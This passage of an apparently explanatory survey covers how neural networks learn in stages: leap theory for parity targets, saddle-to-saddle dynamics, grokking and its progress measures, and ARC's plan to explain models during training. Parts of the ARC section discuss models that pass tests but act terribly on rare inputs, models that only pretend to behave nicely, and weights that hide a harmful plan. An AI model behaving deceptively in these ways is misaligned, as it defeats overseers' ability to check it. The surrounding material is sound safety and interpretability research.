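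The same arithmetic explains the plateaus. If the four relevant weights have a common size α, then α grows at a rate proportional to α^3, so 1/α^2 falls at a constant rate. As α grows from 0.1 to 1, 1/α^2 falls from 100 to 1. After 76 per cent of that time, α has only doubled to 0.2, and after 97 per cent it is 0.5. The neuron's contribution to the right answer depends on the product of all four weights, which is 0.0001 at the start, 0.0016 when α is 0.2 and 0.06 when α is 0.5. The loss therefore hardly moves for most of that time and then drops quickly. Abbe and colleagues use this simplified picture to motivate their proof. In a real run, the relevant weights do not stay equal, and different neurons take off at different times.

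During such a plateau, the weights are near a *saddle point*, where the loss has no slope in any direction but would fall if the weights moved far enough in certain directions. When a target has several jumps, training moves from one saddle to the next, which researchers call saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

### Proof and conjecture

The general claim about leaps is a conjecture. It covers fully connected networks trained on squared error with fresh examples, inputs that are independent and either ±1 or drawn from a bell curve, and targets that depend on a fixed number of variables as d grows. The same three researchers proved results for leap 1 in 2022, for two-layer networks under a particular scaling. Their 2023 proof goes beyond leap 1, but only for bell-curve inputs and sums of nested products in which each term adds at least two variables. It covers bell-curve counterparts of the two leap-4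 targets in the table, but the step counts for those targets on ±1 inputs rest on the conjecture and on experiments.

The proof also changes the training so that the first layer of weights is fully trained before the second and individual weights can't grow too large. The experiments showed the same pattern with ordinary training. With a constant step size, the theorem gives the right total number of steps but not the shorter waits for the smaller jumps. Proving that the successive waits have the predicted lengths requires adjusting the step size and assuming that the jumps increase in size. What happens when a large jump comes before a small one is still an open theoretical question.

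The proof of the lower bound applies to a related kind of learner, which receives noisy estimates of the target's correlation with functions it chooses. On ±1 inputs, this learner needs at least about d^k queries for a function of leap k. Gradient descent on single examples is not quite this kind of learner, so the agreement between the two counts supports the conjecture but does not prove it.

Some functions are slow to learn even though they have an unbroken chain of simpler parts. The target z1 + z2 + z3 + z1z2z3 has leap 1, but its three variables play identical roles, so training gives them equal weights. The network then takes many more steps to tell them apart and fit the last term. Coefficients of 1, 2 and 3 on the first three terms would remove this symmetry, and coefficients chosen at random would almost never produce it.

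After finding the relevant variables, a network must still learn how the target combines them. Suppose a target depends on 50 variables and has a single-variable term for each, plus one parity over 25 of them. Its leap is 1, because the single-variable terms reveal every variable. The network would still have to learn the parity, which Abbe and colleagues note may be hard even when the relevant variables are known. With a fixed, small number of variables, this extra work is only a constant, so the theory can leave it out.

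#### Repeated examples and uneven inputs

Most practical training reuses some of its data. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) shows that with two gradient steps in a row on the same batch, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to learn a polynomial of a single hidden direction in normally distributed inputs. One such polynomial, z1³ − 3z1, has leap 3 and would need about d^2 examples if each were used only once. At d = 100, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples instead of 100. So part of the predicted need for examples comes from using each one only once. The difficulty of learning parity on ±1 inputs depends less on this restriction, because a lower bound cited by Barak and colleagues covers a wider class of learners that use noisy averages.

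The assumption of evenly balanced inputs matters more. Suppose that every input is +1 three-quarters of the time, so that its average is 0.5. Write each variable as 0.5 + y, where y averages zero. Multiplied out, z1z2z3z4 becomes

0.0625 + 0.125(y1 + y2 + y3 + y4) + … + y1y2y3y4,

with a term for every subset of the four. The parity now has single-variable parts that a network can find one at a time, and its leap has fallen from 4 to 1. According to *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025), most functions of a few ±1 variables have leap 1 once the inputs are no longer uniform, and a two-layer network of finite width can learn them in a time proportional to d. (If the biases differ from one variable to the next, they also break ties like the one above.)

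Whether a capability has simpler steps therefore depends on the data as well as the task. The words in a text are neither balanced nor independent, so a task that looks like a hard parity may contain many partial clues. Simon and colleagues list targets that depend on a few hidden directions among the solvable settings of deep learning, which they compare to the hydrogen atom in physics. The comparison seems fair for the mechanism, but it doesn't justify applying the step counts to a language model.

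### Steady progress on a task without simpler parts

A single parity on balanced inputs is the opposite of a staircase, but networks can still learn it if it involves few variables. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on products of two, three or four variables among 10, 20 or 30 inputs, varying the batch size, the loss and the distribution of starting weights. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to a solution within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. Almost all the networks plateaued for a long time and then improved suddenly.

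Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that training wanders at random until it stumbles on the right set. A random search would sometimes succeed at once, but none of a million training runs finished much sooner than usual. How long training took to succeed depended mostly on the starting weights and little on which examples arrived. If training were a random search, a very wide network would amount to many searches in parallel, but it was not correspondingly faster.

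Alternatively, the slope of the loss can indicate the right variables while the loss itself is flat. Barak and colleagues show this for one neuron whose weights all start at 1. Suppose the target is the product of two variables out of five, and the neuron is active when at least three of its five inputs are +1. With a simple loss that rewards agreement with the target, the average slope has a size of exactly 3/16 for each of the two relevant weights and 1/16 for each of the other three. The neuron cannot compute the product and its score would not improve, but training changes the two relevant weights the most. Barak and colleagues call the difference between relevant and irrelevant slopes a *Fourier gap*. For a product of k variables among n, it shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), the same rate as the signal in the staircase theory.

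#### How they measured it

Barak and colleagues looked for this hidden progress in three ways. First, they plotted a neuron's weights during training. The weights on the relevant variables gradually separated from the rest, and the loss began to fall only once they were larger than all the others.

They also computed the Fourier gap itself at successive steps by averaging the slope over all 2^n possible inputs, which is feasible only for small n. For a neuron with a wave-shaped response, the gap was positive at the start and grew during training. Their theory explains the initial gap but not its growth.

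A third quantity was the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value:

ρ(t) = max over i of |w_i(t) − w_i(0)|.

A weight that moves at random travels a distance that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, while one that the gradient consistently pushes in one direction travels a distance proportional to the number of steps, which eventually stands out. During the plateau, ρ rose in a way that clearly differed from its behavior when training on random labels. Unlike the Fourier gap, ρ can be computed without knowing the right variables beforehand.

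As Barak and colleagues say, a steadily rising quantity is weak evidence by itself. If a program worked through the 3.9 million sets in a fixed order, the number of sets it had tried would rise steadily and would predict when it finished, even though the program would have learned only which sets were wrong. The weights are stronger evidence because the theory gives a reason for them to grow, and because the loss falls when they overtake the other weights.

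The checkpoints of a parity run form a gradual series in time, and the weights at each one help the next one's weights grow. But they are not stages of increasing difficulty, because no checkpoint on the plateau performs a simpler version of the task. Abbe and colleagues prove something similar for a target that is a single product, with Gaussian inputs. If training of the first layer stops well before the usual time and the network is narrow enough, no choice of second-layer weights can fit the target at all. Testing such a checkpoint for partial skills would find none, even though the run was on course to succeed.

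#### Parts without credit

A finished network may contain components that training never rewarded separately. Barak and colleagues built three-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs. Such a network can represent a product of four inputs only by combining products of pairs. When the layers are trained one at a time, the average slope for the first layer is zero, because the product of a pair is uncorrelated with the product of four. When Barak and colleagues trained all the layers together, all ten runs succeeded within 20,000 steps, for up to 30 inputs. In joint training, the first layer's slope depends on what the later layers do with its output, so the pairs and their combination develop together. A researcher who found the pairs in the finished network would therefore be wrong to infer that it had learned them first.

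The same target can produce a plateau followed by a sudden drop in error, or a steady decline, depending on the network. For products of linear sums, each over its own group of inputs, Barak and colleagues prove that nearly all of the training time passes before the error falls below 49 per cent. With four groups of 100 inputs, the remaining time is on the order of one per cent of the total. But in experiments with large batches and very wide two-layer networks whose neurons raise their input to the k-th power, the error fell steadily from the start. In some runs with a limited set of examples, the network also fitted the training data long before it could solve new cases.

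### Supplying the intermediate answers

A trainer can supply simpler terms rather than rely on the target to contain them. For z1z2z3z4, the partial answers could be p = z1z2 and q = pz3, which leaves qz4 as the full answer. If the network receives each partial answer as an extra input for the next product, it only has to learn products of two numbers. By the leap formula, each product takes about d training steps, so at d = 100 all three take a few hundred steps instead of a million.

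Wies, Levine and Shashua proved a general result of this type in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022). It applies to models that read and write sequences, and to tasks that split into a manageable number of simple subtasks, each depending on only a few earlier results. Some of these tasks, including parity over a large hidden subset of the inputs, can't be learned from the final answers alone but become learnable when the training sequences contain the answers to the subtasks. The proof uses a recurrent network, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time.

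*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extended the result to a one-layer transformer, a simplified form of the design behind current language models. Without intermediate answers, gradient-based training with finite precision needs many steps to learn parity. If the loss also scores the partial parities, and the model receives the correct earlier ones while it predicts the next, a single gradient update is enough. Learning is harder when the model has to rely on its own partial answers, but it can still learn efficiently with additional data used to check the intermediate steps.

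These proofs establish that intermediate answers can make an impractical task easy. They do not show that a model trained without such answers learned the same steps. The partial parities also reveal much of the solution, since a label for z1z2 shows that z1 and z2 matter, and whoever writes the label must already know this. Saved checkpoints of a teacher network can provide similar hints without anyone listing the steps by hand.

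### Stages that come from the network's own parts

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) describes simplicity by the number of units a network effectively uses, rather than by the variables in the target, as leaps do. A unit may be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that scans an image) or an attention head (a part that moves information between positions in a sequence). In many networks with small starting weights, training first finds the best solution that one unit could express, pauses, then finds one that needs two units.

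Two general facts make this possible. First, if a small network is at a point where the gradient of its loss is zero, a larger network of the same design has points that compute the same function and also have zero gradient. Copying the small network and leaving the extra unit switched off gives one such point. These points are usually saddles in the larger network, since the extra unit could lower the loss. Second, units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so under idealised training with very small steps they remain identical, and the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. Zhang and colleagues prove both facts for fully connected, convolutional and attention layers.

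The argument that training actually moves from saddle to saddle uses simpler two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. One case is a linear network, whose output is a matrix times the input, trained on data containing several patterns of different strength. While the weights are small, the part of them aligned with a pattern of strength s grows as e^(st). If two patterns have strengths 2 and 1, and the weights for both start at 0.001, then by the time the stronger pattern has grown a thousandfold, to 1, the weaker has grown only about 32-fold, to 0.03. At that point the network has in effect learned only the stronger pattern, and a plateau follows while the weaker one grows. If the strengths were equal, the network would learn both patterns at the same time, without that plateau.

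In a simple form of attention, the delay comes from differences between the units' starting weights, which make some units start learning quickly before others even if the data doesn't favour an order. Two loss curves with the same staircase shape can therefore need different explanations, one from the data and one from the random seed. Zhang and colleagues also note that the same architectures can train smoothly, without stages, with different starting weights.

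For deep networks, the evidence covers less of the training run. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves that, in the best direction for leaving the first saddle, a single pattern dominates the deeper layers, increasingly so with depth. It only suggests that more saddles follow in sequence. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyzes the training of a small attention model one saddle at a time, starting from weights of size ε. In the first stage, the weights outside the attention block grow quickly into a single pattern, over a time proportional to ln(1/ε). The attention weights stay at about size ε during this stage because the leading term that would make them grow is zero at the starting saddle.

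## Building the explanation while the model trains

A mathematician can list the parts of a staircase function before any network learns it. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, which has billions of weights, too many for anyone to compile one by hand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of aligning AI systems with human intent, wants a program to do it. This program, the explainer, would follow every update during training and extend an explanation of what the weights contain.

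Such an explanation would describe how the model computes its output. The history of training would only be used to find the explanation. People probably could not read it, since ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows it to be about as long as the list of weights and to be written in a formal language that does not exist yet. Another program, the estimator, would use it to calculate how often the model does something, such as giving a wrong answer or causing a catastrophe.

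The estimator is not allowed to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones, because a model might behave well in every test and still do something terrible on a rare input. Suppose someone tries the two-digit adder on 100 of its 10,000 problems and it gets them all right. Ordinary sampling would put its accuracy near 100 per cent. An estimator that has no explanation, and treats the network's answers as random guesses that are right once in 200 tries, would count the 100 known successes and add about 50 more for the other 9,900 problems, giving an estimate of 1.5 per cent. If the explanation showed that the network adds by columns, the estimator could calculate that the untested answers are right too.

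### From one step to the next

Paul Christiano, who now directs ARC, argued in 2022 that searching for such explanations could be computationally feasible. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, he assumes that researchers have a formal definition of an explanation and a program that checks candidates against it. He first considers the hope that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model. If so, 175 billion parameters would be enough to explain why GPT-3, an early large language model, associates "happy" with "smile".

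Suppose training worked by exhaustive search. A tiny model with 20 bits of weights has about a million possible settings, and a program could try them all. If the explanation also fits into 20 bits, it too has about a million candidates. If checking an explanation takes about as long as testing a model, then finding the explanation takes about as long as finding the model. The limit on length matters because ten extra bits would make the search for the explanation 1,024 times as long.

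Real models are far too large for this, so Christiano turns to local search, in which a program tries random small changes to the model and keeps one that lowers the loss. He applies the limit on length to each change. If a good explanation exists at step N, the change that turns it into a good explanation at step N+1 should be no larger than the change to the model. If each change takes 20 bits to specify, the explainer would try about a billion changes over 1,000 steps. If it waited until the end to search for all 20,000 bits at once, it would face 2^20,000 candidates.

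The condition on each step is stronger than the condition on total length. Suppose an adder answers from a memorised table while a column method slowly forms in other weights, and then one small update makes it switch to the column method. An explanation that covered only the table would need a complete rewrite, but one that had also recorded the column method as it formed would need only a short correction. The weights in the parity networks of Barak and colleagues similarly grew steadily while the score stayed flat, so an explainer that watched only the scores would miss that growth.

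Christiano does not extend the argument to gradient descent, which he says is more complicated to analyze, but he finds success very plausible if local search works. Gradient descent differs greatly from random search because it follows the slopes of the loss instead of trying candidates, which is why it finds models that random search never would. To keep up, the explainer would need a similar shortcut, a loss for explanations whose slopes lead towards better ones. Counting bits cannot show that such slopes exist.

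In one narrow case, it is possible to see how the explanation could keep up. ARC studies a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer of weights stays random and training changes only the second. Before its final step, the network computes

f(x) = Σ v_i h_i(x),

where h_i(x) is the response of hidden neuron i and v_i is its trained weight. The explanation is a list of coefficients for a polynomial that approximates f. Because the responses h_i stay fixed, every coefficient is a weighted sum of the v_i, and a change in the v_i fixes the change in the coefficients. The explanation at step N+1 is the one at step N plus a correction calculated from the update. ARC believes that it can learn the coefficients in parallel with gradient descent, but in 2025 it had only partly solved the problem of computing the network's average output from them. If training also changed the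 first layer, the h_i would change and this simple sum would no longer work.

#### The general claim

ARC now puts the general claim as follows. For every training algorithm that turns a random seed into weights, there is an explaining algorithm that turns the same seed into an explanation, in a comparable amount of time. With that explanation, and with time for about 1/ε² runs of the model, the estimator's average squared error should be at most

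ε² × the variance of the model's output.

The estimator must be at least as accurate as sampling with the same computing time. For a model that is right half the time, 10,000 sampled runs give a typical error of half a percentage point, so an estimator given the time those runs take can have a typical error no larger than that. The explainer can't meet this requirement by writing down one average, because the estimator has to answer questions picked at random. If explaining took as long as training, the total computing time would double.

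The explainer can also record facts about selection that nobody could recover from the weights. Suppose a developer generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. An analyst who received only that network might find no structure that accounts for the high average, because there is none. An explainer that watched the selection would know that the network was chosen for its high average. ARC accepts that the explainer may assert this, even though the estimator can't verify it.

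### Gliders in the Game of Life

Christiano gives a case in which the explanation is longer than the thing it explains. In the Game of Life, every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, shifted diagonally by one cell.

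ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes hypothetical scientists who can observe only two cells, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each is alive in 0.1 per cent of steps. If they were independent, B would come alive 100 steps after A in 0.0001 per cent of steps, but it does so in 0.01 per cent, a hundred times as often. The scientists train a model that reproduces these observations by filling a large grid at random, with 10 per cent of cells alive, and applying the game's rules for 1,000 steps.

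A simple estimate treats all cells as independent. The expected share of live cells falls from 10 per cent to 5, then to about 0.75, with no connection between A and B. ARC improves the estimate by accounting for gliders. The chance that a given cell starts one is about 0.004 per cent, the path ahead is probably empty, and a glider that crosses A reaches B 100 steps later. The estimated rate of the pattern rises to about 0.004 per cent, which is 40 times the rate for independent cells but less than half the observed rate. The new estimate leaves out gliders that form after the start.

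According to ARC, the rules take up perhaps 200 bits, while the explanation for some correlation might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. By the earlier count, those 50 extra bits would make an exhaustive search about 10^15 times longer. Watching the model train would not help much either, because the model learns the rules, and gliders appear only when the rules run. A record of how the weights changed need not contain a glider.

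Christiano replies that gliders can cause a strong correlation only because they often arise by chance. One cell in 25,000 starts a glider, so a random grid of 500 by 500 cells would contain about ten. A search that uses as much computing time as one run of the model would therefore find them. A fixed pattern of 250 cells with 25 alive has a probability of about 5 × 10^−36 of appearing at a given place in the starting grid, which is far too low to matter. The pattern could matter if the rules tend to build it, but then a simulation would also produce it.

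A search that came across a glider would still have to recognise that the glider, and not something else on the grid, causes the correlation. Christiano relies on the program that checks explanations to do this. He ends with a looser limit, which he calls the key conjecture, that finding an explanation takes no more work than finding the model and running it. He supports it by saying that it looks plausible and that ARC has found no clear counterexample.

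### Scrambled programs

Under Christiano's argument, explaining a model while it trains looks practical. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, argues in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that doing so may also be necessary, because a finished program can be impossible to understand.

Two programs of the same length can give the same output for every input but work differently. For example, one might add with a table and the other by columns, with some idle code to make the lengths equal. A scrambler that rewrites either program as a tangled one that still adds correctly achieves *indistinguishability obfuscation* if nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell which of the two it started from. Someone who had watched a programmer write the original would know which method it used.

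Winer notes that most cryptographers believe such scramblers are possible. He says they prevent an observer from learning anything beyond the program's inputs and outputs, which is a stronger claim than the formal definition makes. The definition only compares programs that behave identically, so scrambling need not hide a feature that every short program for a task shares.

If someone scrambled a model's weights in this way, examining them afterwards would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to record each piece of structure as training adds it. Whenever the model learned something, the explainer would add it to the explanation. It might be a scientific fact, such as that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys ozone, or a rule of thumb about which moves to consider in Go. An estimator with access to all of these would have the same information as the model, so it would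 detect a harmful plan that relied on an obscure fact.

The argument is about what could happen. Nobody has shown that gradient descent scrambles a method the way a cryptographic scrambler would, and researchers have recovered complete methods from some finished small networks. So the argument is a reason not to rely on the finished weights if a model might be hiding something, but it doesn't show that an ordinary language model's weights are unreadable.

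This approach also requires a nearly continuous record of training, because a great deal of structure could form between one public checkpoint and the next. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, considers a company that only does further training on a base model from 2024. He thinks this could make the plan unworkable, and that ARC might have to ask for a new model. The company could try to repeat the old run with the explainer attached, but Ai2 found with OLMo 2 that training at that scale does not repeat exactly.

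### Whether a recipe is an explanation

A complete record of training can be very short. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without a training set of human games. As Winer points out, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to specify the whole network. Anyone with these and enough computers could regenerate every weight and checkpoint. Lillicrap and Kording made a similar case for describing a network by its training code. A language model's record could not be this short, because it would have to include all of the training text.

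AlphaZero's recipe is complete, but it is slow to use, because learning anything about the trained network from it requires repeating the training, which only reproduces the weights one wanted to explain. The recipe also doesn't show how the network works. Two adders might have recipes that differ only in the seed, yet one might store its carry pairs while the other adds and compares, and nobody could tell from the seeds which was which.

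ARC has a criterion that excludes such recipes. It calls a program *efficiently compressible* if a much shorter program can rebuild it in time proportional to its length. AlphaZero's recipe is much shorter than the network, but rebuilding the network from it takes the whole of training. ARC hopes that any structure that would mislead an estimator also permits an efficient compression, which can serve as the explanation. ARC says it is unclear whether an explainer could find that compression during training.

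Winer suggests that the explanation might be a series of programs, starting with the short recipe and followed by longer ones that run faster and faster. A faster program would have to store some results that the recipe has to work out again, plausibly including rules of thumb about good moves. This would bring the series closer to describing the mechanism. Winer calls this part of ARC's work half-baked.

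### The dispute over ARC's plan

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt the plan. He published his objections in 2025, and ARC announced them on its blog. He puts the chances of the ambitious version working at about zero, while his colleagues usually said 10 to 20 per cent.

Matolcsi's greatest worry is about facts that a model picks up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation has to accept such regularities as given. But if it may also accept that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, it will miss a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi saw no way to decide which regularities an explanation may accept.

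He also doubts that the explainer would work on the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. An explainer rewarded for deeper explanations might try to rediscover gravity. That could take far longer than training the model did, which would break Christiano's limit on resources, and the explainer might use up its resources before it got to any deception.

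In 2025 ARC was still prepared to treat some logical facts as given, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to take only facts about the outside data as given. For a chess program, the estimator should work out from the rules and the weights how much losing a queen lowers the chance of winning, with less computation than playing many games would take. ARC replies that a method that prefers simple facts about the data would accept "Obama follows Barack" but not "the model behaves nicely", because the latter is about as complicated as the model itself.

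The answer to the worry about effort is similar. The explainer would record all the structure the model has learned, instead of choosing which questions deserve an explanation. In comments on Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC distinguishes this structure from the endless unstructured detail in a model's behaviour, which the estimator would capture more finely with more computing time. Recording all the structure is a clearer target, and the explainer would not have to rediscover gravity for a model that never learned it. ARC admits that it is also a larger task. The explainer would still have to deal with real data eventually. One ARC member who had wanted to leave that question until later conceded to Matolcsi that any realistic use would have to address it, because realistic models learn from real data.

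Another objection is to the belief underlying the plan, that every surprising mathematical fact has a reason not much longer than the fact itself. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle. The possible counterexample that most worries Matolcsi is the Hadamard conjecture, that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with sides of that length, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a short reason why it is true.

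Christiano considers the principle very likely to be true. In *Returning to ARC* he gives less than even odds to a second claim, that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. This is a general form of his 2022 conjecture, and he is hopeful about it because mathematicians have managed to explain the phenomena they found by hand. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

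The results so far are mostly about untrained networks. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of random networks more efficiently than sampling, and it doesn't need an explanation of the network because random weights contain no learned structure. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of structure learned in training. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks. Fully explaining the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of very small networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list, would be a huge milestone.

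## Small models taken apart at every checkpoint

ARC wants a program that can explain any network while it trains. Researchers have produced less complete explanations by hand for a few small networks. They worked out the main mechanism of the trained network, then examined earlier checkpoints to see when it formed. In the best-known case, accuracy on new problems jumped late in training, but the mechanism behind the jump had already been developing for thousands of steps.

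### Grokking

*Grokking* is a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising. Early in training, the network answers almost every training problem correctly but does badly on problems it wasn't trained on. Much later, its accuracy on those problems rises sharply, often to nearly 100 per cent. Power and co-authors first reported the delay in 2022 in small transformers trained on arithmetic. Other kinds of network soon showed it too, according to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), though some researchers had suspected that transformers were the cause.

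Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (so 100 + 50 gives 37). They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible problems, for 40,000 passes through the data (epochs). The network soon fitted all its training problems, but its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs.

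#### Addition by rotation

The finished network represents numbers as angles. On a clock with 113 hours, adding 50 to 100 means turning the hand 50 hours past 100, which brings it to 37. The network uses several such clocks, each with a different frequency k, and adding 1 turns a clock's hand by an angle of w = 2πk/113.

The network first converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. Its attention heads and neurons then multiply these to obtain the position of the hand after both turns:

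cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

with a similar formula for the sine. Finally, the output weights score every possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals 1 only when c is correct.

One clock separates right and wrong answers poorly. At frequency 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer off by eight scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112 and a full turn is 113. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer off by eight scores about 1.4.

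Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a single frequency.

#### Restricted and excluded loss

With the mechanism known, Nanda and colleagues could look for it at earlier stages of the run. Any output of the network can be written as a sum of waves in a and b:

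output = constant + key waves + other waves,

where the key waves are those of the five frequencies in the final network. *Restricted loss* is the loss of the network when only the constant and the key waves remain. It is low if the rotation method alone can solve the problems. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after removing the key waves. A memorised table should be spread over many waves, so a network that relies on one would lose little from this removal, while a network that relies on rotation would lose a great deal.

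These two progress measures divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the ordinary loss curves barely change. But excluded loss rises, because the network increasingly uses rotation to solve training problems it had first memorised. Performance on new problems jumps during cleanup, when the rotation circuit is already in place and the network sheds the memorised answers, which had been interfering with rotation on those problems.

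The measures also help explain why training favoured the circuit even though its growth did not visibly reduce the loss on the data. The sum of squared weights fell while the circuit formed and fell faster during cleanup. This is consistent with weight decay being the cause, because the rotation method reaches the same loss with smaller weights. Experiments with different training settings support this explanation. Grokking took longer with weaker weight decay and did not happen without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions). Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not.

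The amount of data also mattered. Networks trained on at least 60 per cent of the problems generalised with no delay, and those trained on 10 or 20 per cent had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the rotation method needs weights of the same size for any number of examples. If so, a grokked network that is trained further on far fewer examples should return to memorising and stop generalising, because memorising would then take smaller weights. Varma and co-authors made this prediction in 2023 and confirmed it. Barez and colleagues count the result as evidence that the two circuits compete.

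Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis with four more random seeds. All the networks added by rotation and had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400. Each network used a different set of three or four frequencies, and they went through the later phases at different times. The three phases are therefore a property of the training procedure, but the particular frequencies are specific to each run.

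Grokking may not always require weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple statistical model that can grok without it. The model learns one useful signal but also fits irrelevant inputs, which can keep test accuracy down even when its coefficient for the useful signal is nearly correct. The delay before it generalises depends on the starting weights, the strength of the signal, the regularisation and the number of examples per input dimension. Two runs with similar curves can therefore be slow to generalise for different reasons.

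### The hindsight objection

Nanda and colleagues could compute restricted loss only because they had already trained the network and found its five frequencies. Barez and colleagues describe this as the usual procedure for progress measures. Someone watching the run at epoch 5,000 would have seen flat curves and would not have known which frequencies to keep. The measures therefore trace progress toward a known outcome, and nobody could have used them to predict that outcome during the run. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

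As in the parity experiments, a steadily improving number is weak evidence by itself. Restricted loss is more informative because it would have stayed high until the jump if the network had assembled its circuit in the last few hundred epochs. It fell early, which is evidence that the circuit grew gradually, even though the researchers knew what to look for. The objection therefore weakens claims of prediction more than the explanation of this run.

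Understanding one finished network can also help researchers study the next. Addition modulo 113 has only 56 distinct frequencies, so a researcher who expects a new network to add by rotation could track all of them during training without knowing which ones the network will use. This doesn't help with a capability that no earlier network has had.

#### Signals that do not need the circuit

Several researchers have since looked for warnings of grokking that do not depend on the network's algorithm. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, uses the arrangement of the network's internal activity on problems left out of training. Each correct answer defines a class, and the signal is

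ILDR = average squared distance between class centres / average squared distance of examples from their own centre.

The ratio rises when problems with the same answer move closer together and problems with different answers move apart. Golwala raises a warning when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the warning came on average 950 steps before accuracy passed 95 per cent, which happened between steps 4,200 and 5,900. The total size of the weights, an older signal, fell below its own threshold only after accuracy had jumped.

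The lead varied much more between tasks. In single runs it was 400 steps for addition, 2,900 for division and 14,800 for combining rearrangements of five objects, so the warning is a poor guide to when the jump will come. All eight repeated runs went on to generalise, so they cannot show how often the ratio would rise in a run that never does. Golwala also found that changing the learning rate or the weight decay at the warning could bring the jump forward or delay it. But such changes affect the speed of training whenever they are made, so this is weak evidence that the ratio tracks the cause of the jump.

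Truong and Truong (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure spectral entropy, which falls when a matrix concentrates its strength in fewer directions. It fell below about 0.609 in all ten of their runs, on average 1,020 steps before generalisation. With only ten runs, their confidence interval for the share of runs that would behave this way extends down to 69 per cent. They do not claim that the threshold holds for other network designs.

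*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) studies the shape of the loss surface. In Xu's earlier experiments, the weights moved mostly along a single line, and 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation the surface became 10 to 1,000 times more curved in directions perpendicular to that line. Suppressing the perpendicular part of the gradient prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not speed it up. Grokking therefore seems to require movement in those directions, but the rise in curvature alone does not trigger it.

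#### Warnings that failed

Howe (2026, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*) tested whether such signals could forecast generalisation in 466 runs of small transformers on modular arithmetic and image classifiers on handwritten digits. Some runs never generalised, so Howe could count false alarms. In ordinary runs of the image classifiers, the size of the weights gave a useful warning. When Howe held that size fixed, the median warning time dropped to zero, because the signal had depended on a side effect of the usual training recipe.

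Another signal, computed without labels, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a confirmation test Howe had specified in advance, it raised false alarms on new runs that could not generalise. It mainly detected whether Howe had intervened in the run. In one group of arithmetic runs, networks that had formed the right internal structure but never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful networks showed before their jump. A network can therefore make gradual internal progress without ever gaining the capability, and a researcher who studies only successful runs will miss this.

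It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Grokking experiments repeat a small set of problems thousands of times, and Barez and colleagues say nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to pretraining on a vast body of text.

### Induction heads

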